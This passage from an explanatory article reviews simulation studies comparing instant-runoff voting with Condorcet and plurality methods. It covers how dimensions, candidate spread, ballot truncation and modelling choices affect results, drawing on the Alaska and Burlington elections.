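Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reached a less reassuring conclusion about IRV. It simulated more than half a million Senate elections using another national survey, with truncated ballots in some scenarios, and found a "stark, consistent performance gap" between Condorcet methods and the other rules. The studies may disagree partly because McCune and colleagues measured only distance from the median, while Mathematica used several criteria, including whether the majority preferred the winner, which is close to the definition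 of a Condorcet winner.

### From one dimension to four

Older simulations vary the number of dimensions. They mostly report Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a method elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

If voters are evenly spread along a line and three candidates take random positions, IRV fails only when the middle candidate is the Condorcet winner and has the fewest first preferences. The probability of this is exactly 7/36, so IRV's Condorcet efficiency is about 81%. If voters and candidates both follow the same bell curve, it is about 85% with three candidates, 50% with six and 32% with ten. Efficiency is much lower in crowded fields because the candidate nearest the median is likely to have close rivals on both sides.

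The best-known simulations with more than one dimension are by Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, and by Merrill. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces the figures below. "Spread" is how widely the candidates are scattered relative to the voters.

| Simulation | Candidates | Dimensions | Spread of candidates | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
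| Chamberlin and Cohen | 4 | 4, linked | Narrower | 32% | 27% |
| Chamberlin and Cohen | 4 | 4, linked | Equal | 60% | 33% |
| Chamberlin and Cohen | 4 | 4, linked | Wider | 84% | 70% |
| Merrill | 5 | 2, independent | Equal | 83% | 61% |
| Merrill | 5 | 4, independent | Equal | 97% | 81% |
| Merrill | 5 | 2, independent | Half | 38% | 27% |
| Merrill | 5 | 4, independent | Half | 72% | 42% |
| Merrill | 5 | 2, linked | Equal | 78% | 57% |
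| Merrill | 5 | 4, linked | Equal | 86% | 67% |
| Merrill | 5 | 2, linked | Half | 34% | 21% |
| Merrill | 5 | 4, linked | Half | 50% | 28% |

In Merrill's simulations, adding dimensions always makes IRV more likely to elect the Condorcet winner, while correlation between the issues, which makes the electorate more like a line, always makes it less likely. These results are averages over random fields of candidates, so they don't contradict the exclusion-zone theorems, which are about worst cases.

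*Election Simulation Survey* (2023) found a similar result in a smaller simulation with four candidates, where voters leave off their ballots any candidate more than twice as far away as their favorite. With 100 voters, IRV agreed with the Condorcet method 91.4% of the time in two dimensions and 94.8% in three.

The absolute percentages are less trustworthy than the comparisons within each study. With linked issues and equal spread, Chamberlin and Cohen's figure for IRV is 60% and Merrill's is 86%, although Merrill has more candidates, which should lower the figure. The size of the electorate may explain part of the gap. Chamberlin and Cohen used 1,000 voters for the figures above, and with 21 voters their 60% rises to 75%. Merrill used 201 voters, according to Hayes's *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting* (1987).

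Chamberlin and Cohen's four dimensions are also correlated, because they generated each voter's position on the second issue by adding noise to the voter's position on the first, then the third from the second, and the fourth from the third. Based on the correlations Hayes gives, about 68% of the total variation lies along a single combined dimension.

### Why extra dimensions can help the center

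A second dimension lets rivals surround a central candidate, as the earlier example with four rivals on a square showed. But candidates drawn at random tend to be further from the center when there are more dimensions, because they can differ from it on more issues. If voters' positions on every issue follow a bell curve, half of voters are more than 0.67 standard deviations from the center in one dimension, 1.18 in two and 1.83 in four.

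It also takes more rivals to surround a candidate when there are more issues. Four rivals can cover both directions on each of two issues, but only one direction on each of four.

Put one candidate at the exact center of a bell-shaped electorate, and four rivals at the distance that is typical for that number of dimensions. First preferences then divide like this:

| Dimensions | Spread of rivals | Center candidate | Each rival |
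|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal to voters | 19.7% | 20.1% |
| 4 | Equal to voters | 45.3% | 13.7% |
| 2 | Half | 5.4% | 23.7% |
| 4 | Half | 20.9% | 19.8% |

The pattern closely resembles Merrill's. The center candidate is safe in four dimensions with widely spread rivals, has no chance in two dimensions with tightly bunched rivals, and is borderline in the other two cases. Real rivals are not spaced this neatly, which is why IRV elects the Condorcet winner in 83% of Merrill's elections in the first case.

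An extra dimension hurts a central candidate if rivals take positions nearby in new directions, and helps if it mainly moves rivals further away. A forecaster needs to know how the candidates differ on the second issue, as well as whether voters care about it.

### The spread of the candidates

Spread seems to matter more than the number of dimensions. In Merrill's simulations, halving the spread lowers IRV's Condorcet efficiency by 25 to 45 percentage points, while going from two dimensions to four raises it by 8 to 34 points. The first effect is about twice as large on average, though halving the spread and doubling the number of dimensions aren't strictly comparable. When Chamberlin and Cohen changed only the spread, IRV's efficiency went from 32% to 84%.

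When candidates are bunched near the center, the outermost ones have whole regions of voters to themselves, and the central ones split the rest. Accurate Democracy's tables show who wins in Chamberlin and Cohen's tightly bunched elections.

| Winner's place among four candidates, by distance from the center | Condorcet method | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 87% | 33% | 23% |
| Second | 11% | 33% | 27% |
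| Third | 2% | 29% | 12% |
| Furthest | 0% | 5% | 38% |

IRV is good at keeping out the furthest candidate, but among the other three it does little better than a lottery.

Picking at random among bunched candidates does less harm than these percentages suggest, because even the wrong winner is fairly close to the center. Merrill also measured how satisfied voters were with the winner, a question that Holliday and Pacuit have recently revisited. On Merrill's scale, a randomly chosen candidate scores 0 and the best available one scores 100. With two independent issues, IRV scores 91 when the candidates are as spread out as the voters and 52 when they are half as spread out. But when the candidates are less spread out, the difference in satisfaction between a score of 0 and a score of 100 is also smaller.

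This complicates the hope that IRV will draw candidates toward the center. If it did, candidates would bunch more tightly, and the central one would be squeezed more often. Hayes points out that bunching favors outer candidates and a wide spread favors central ones, so at some intermediate spread all distances from the center should be equally attractive.

The median candidate's chances depend on how widely the candidates are spread relative to the voters, and polarization can change both spreads. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) model this on a line from −1 to 1, with one candidate at the median and one rival drawn at random from the voters on each side. When voters are evenly spread, the median candidate gets 25% of first preferences on average and wins a third of the time.

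The effect of a more extreme electorate on the median candidate depends on which voters move. If every voter moves twice as far from the center, nothing changes, because the rivals move out too. If half the voters in the inner half of each side move to the outer half, the median candidate's average share falls to 16%. But if half of those between 0.5 and 0.75 on each side move beyond 0.75, the share rises to 27%. None of these voters would have chosen the median candidate even before moving, and some of them are rival candidates, whose move outward leaves more room in the middle.

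Atkinson and Ganz think that the actual change in the American electorate has left fewer voters in the middle as well as moving those at the edges further out, which is the kind of change that hurts a median candidate.

### Losing by gaining votes

Simulations have also been the main way to estimate how often extra support can make an IRV winner lose, as could have happened to Peltola in Alaska. Using a spatial model, Joseph Ornstein and Robert Norman estimated in 2014 that this is possible in at least 15% of competitive three-candidate elections.

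In a three-candidate race, a Condorcet winner who wins under IRV can't lose by moving up on some ballots. If nothing else changes, the winner's first preferences can't fall and no other candidate's can rise, so the winner still reaches the final round and beats the remaining opponent. The paradox can therefore occur only if IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner in the original election, or if there was no Condorcet winner.

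On a line with complete ballots, that means a center squeeze. Squeezes are common in simulations (19% in the evenly spread example above), so an estimate of 15% is not surprising, but they are much rarer in the American elections tallied earlier. Ornstein and Norman's estimate is for competitive races, so it is best read as a warning about contests with three strong candidates.

### Invented electorates

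An obvious objection is that these results follow from invented electorates. The shape of the distribution alone can reverse a result. In the earlier example, with voters spread evenly in a cube, six rivals eliminated the center candidate. With a bell-shaped electorate in three dimensions and six rivals at the typical distance, the center candidate leads with 17.4% to each rival's 13.8%.

Using survey data doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers still have to turn the answers into positions. McCune and colleagues' two versions of the Alaska electorate use the same respondents and differ only in where they place people who call themselves middle of the road.

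| Alaska, four candidates, complete rankings | Condorcet winner | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 0.097 | 0.132 |
| Three clusters | 0.057 | 0.064 |

Moving these people halves the IRV winner's distance from the median, a bigger change than switching from IRV to a Condorcet method makes in either version. The candidates are chosen just as artificially. They are four voters picked at random, so they could all be strong Republicans, and no party or primary has tested whether any of them could win votes.

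Simulated electorates are invented, but analysts can check them against real ballots. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes research that took every possible set of three candidates from real elections, tested whether policy differences explained the rankings, and found overwhelming evidence that they mattered. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found that a two-dimensional model fitted three-candidate rankings reasonably well and that a one-dimensional model did not.

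In that finding, the one-dimensional model's failure is stronger evidence than the two-dimensional model's success, because a two-dimensional model is hard to rule out. A two-dimensional bell curve has four adjustable numbers to match five independent shares, so it should come fairly close in any single election. A close fit across many elections would be more meaningful.

Fitting can also show that a simulated field is unrealistic. Accurate Democracy reports that Tideman built three-candidate elections from survey answers and found that even plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 95% of them. In the bell-curve simulation on a line, plurality did so in only about 71% of elections. One likely reason is that real fields often have a weak third candidate, while simulations tend to generate three plausible ones.

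Another approach is to simulate several kinds of electorate and see which conclusions hold across them. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules on elections generated from two surveys, two spatial models and two models with random rankings. Most of the rules satisfied voters almost equally well overall, but IRV was one of the two most resistant to strategic voting.

Matching a model to a single statistic isn't enough, however, because models that match it can still give different results. McCune and colleagues' two truncation models both produce about the right number of ballots that name only one candidate, but the IRV winner is 3% further from the median than the Condorcet winner in one model and 18% further in the other.

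The ballots from Alaska and Burlington help to choose between these two explanations of truncation. If voters truncate at random, every candidate's supporters should do it equally often. If voters instead leave out distant candidates, the middle candidate's supporters should truncate least, because neither rival is very far from them. In Alaska's August election, 21% of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else, compared with 31% of Peltola's and 36% of Palin's. In Burlington, the figures for the last three candidates were 18% for Montroll, 19% for Kiss and 39% for Wright. The middle candidate has the lowest rate in both elections, as the distance model predicts, though only narrowly in Burlington. The model also does not explain why Wright's supporters truncated about twice as often as Kiss's, unless they were much further from the center.
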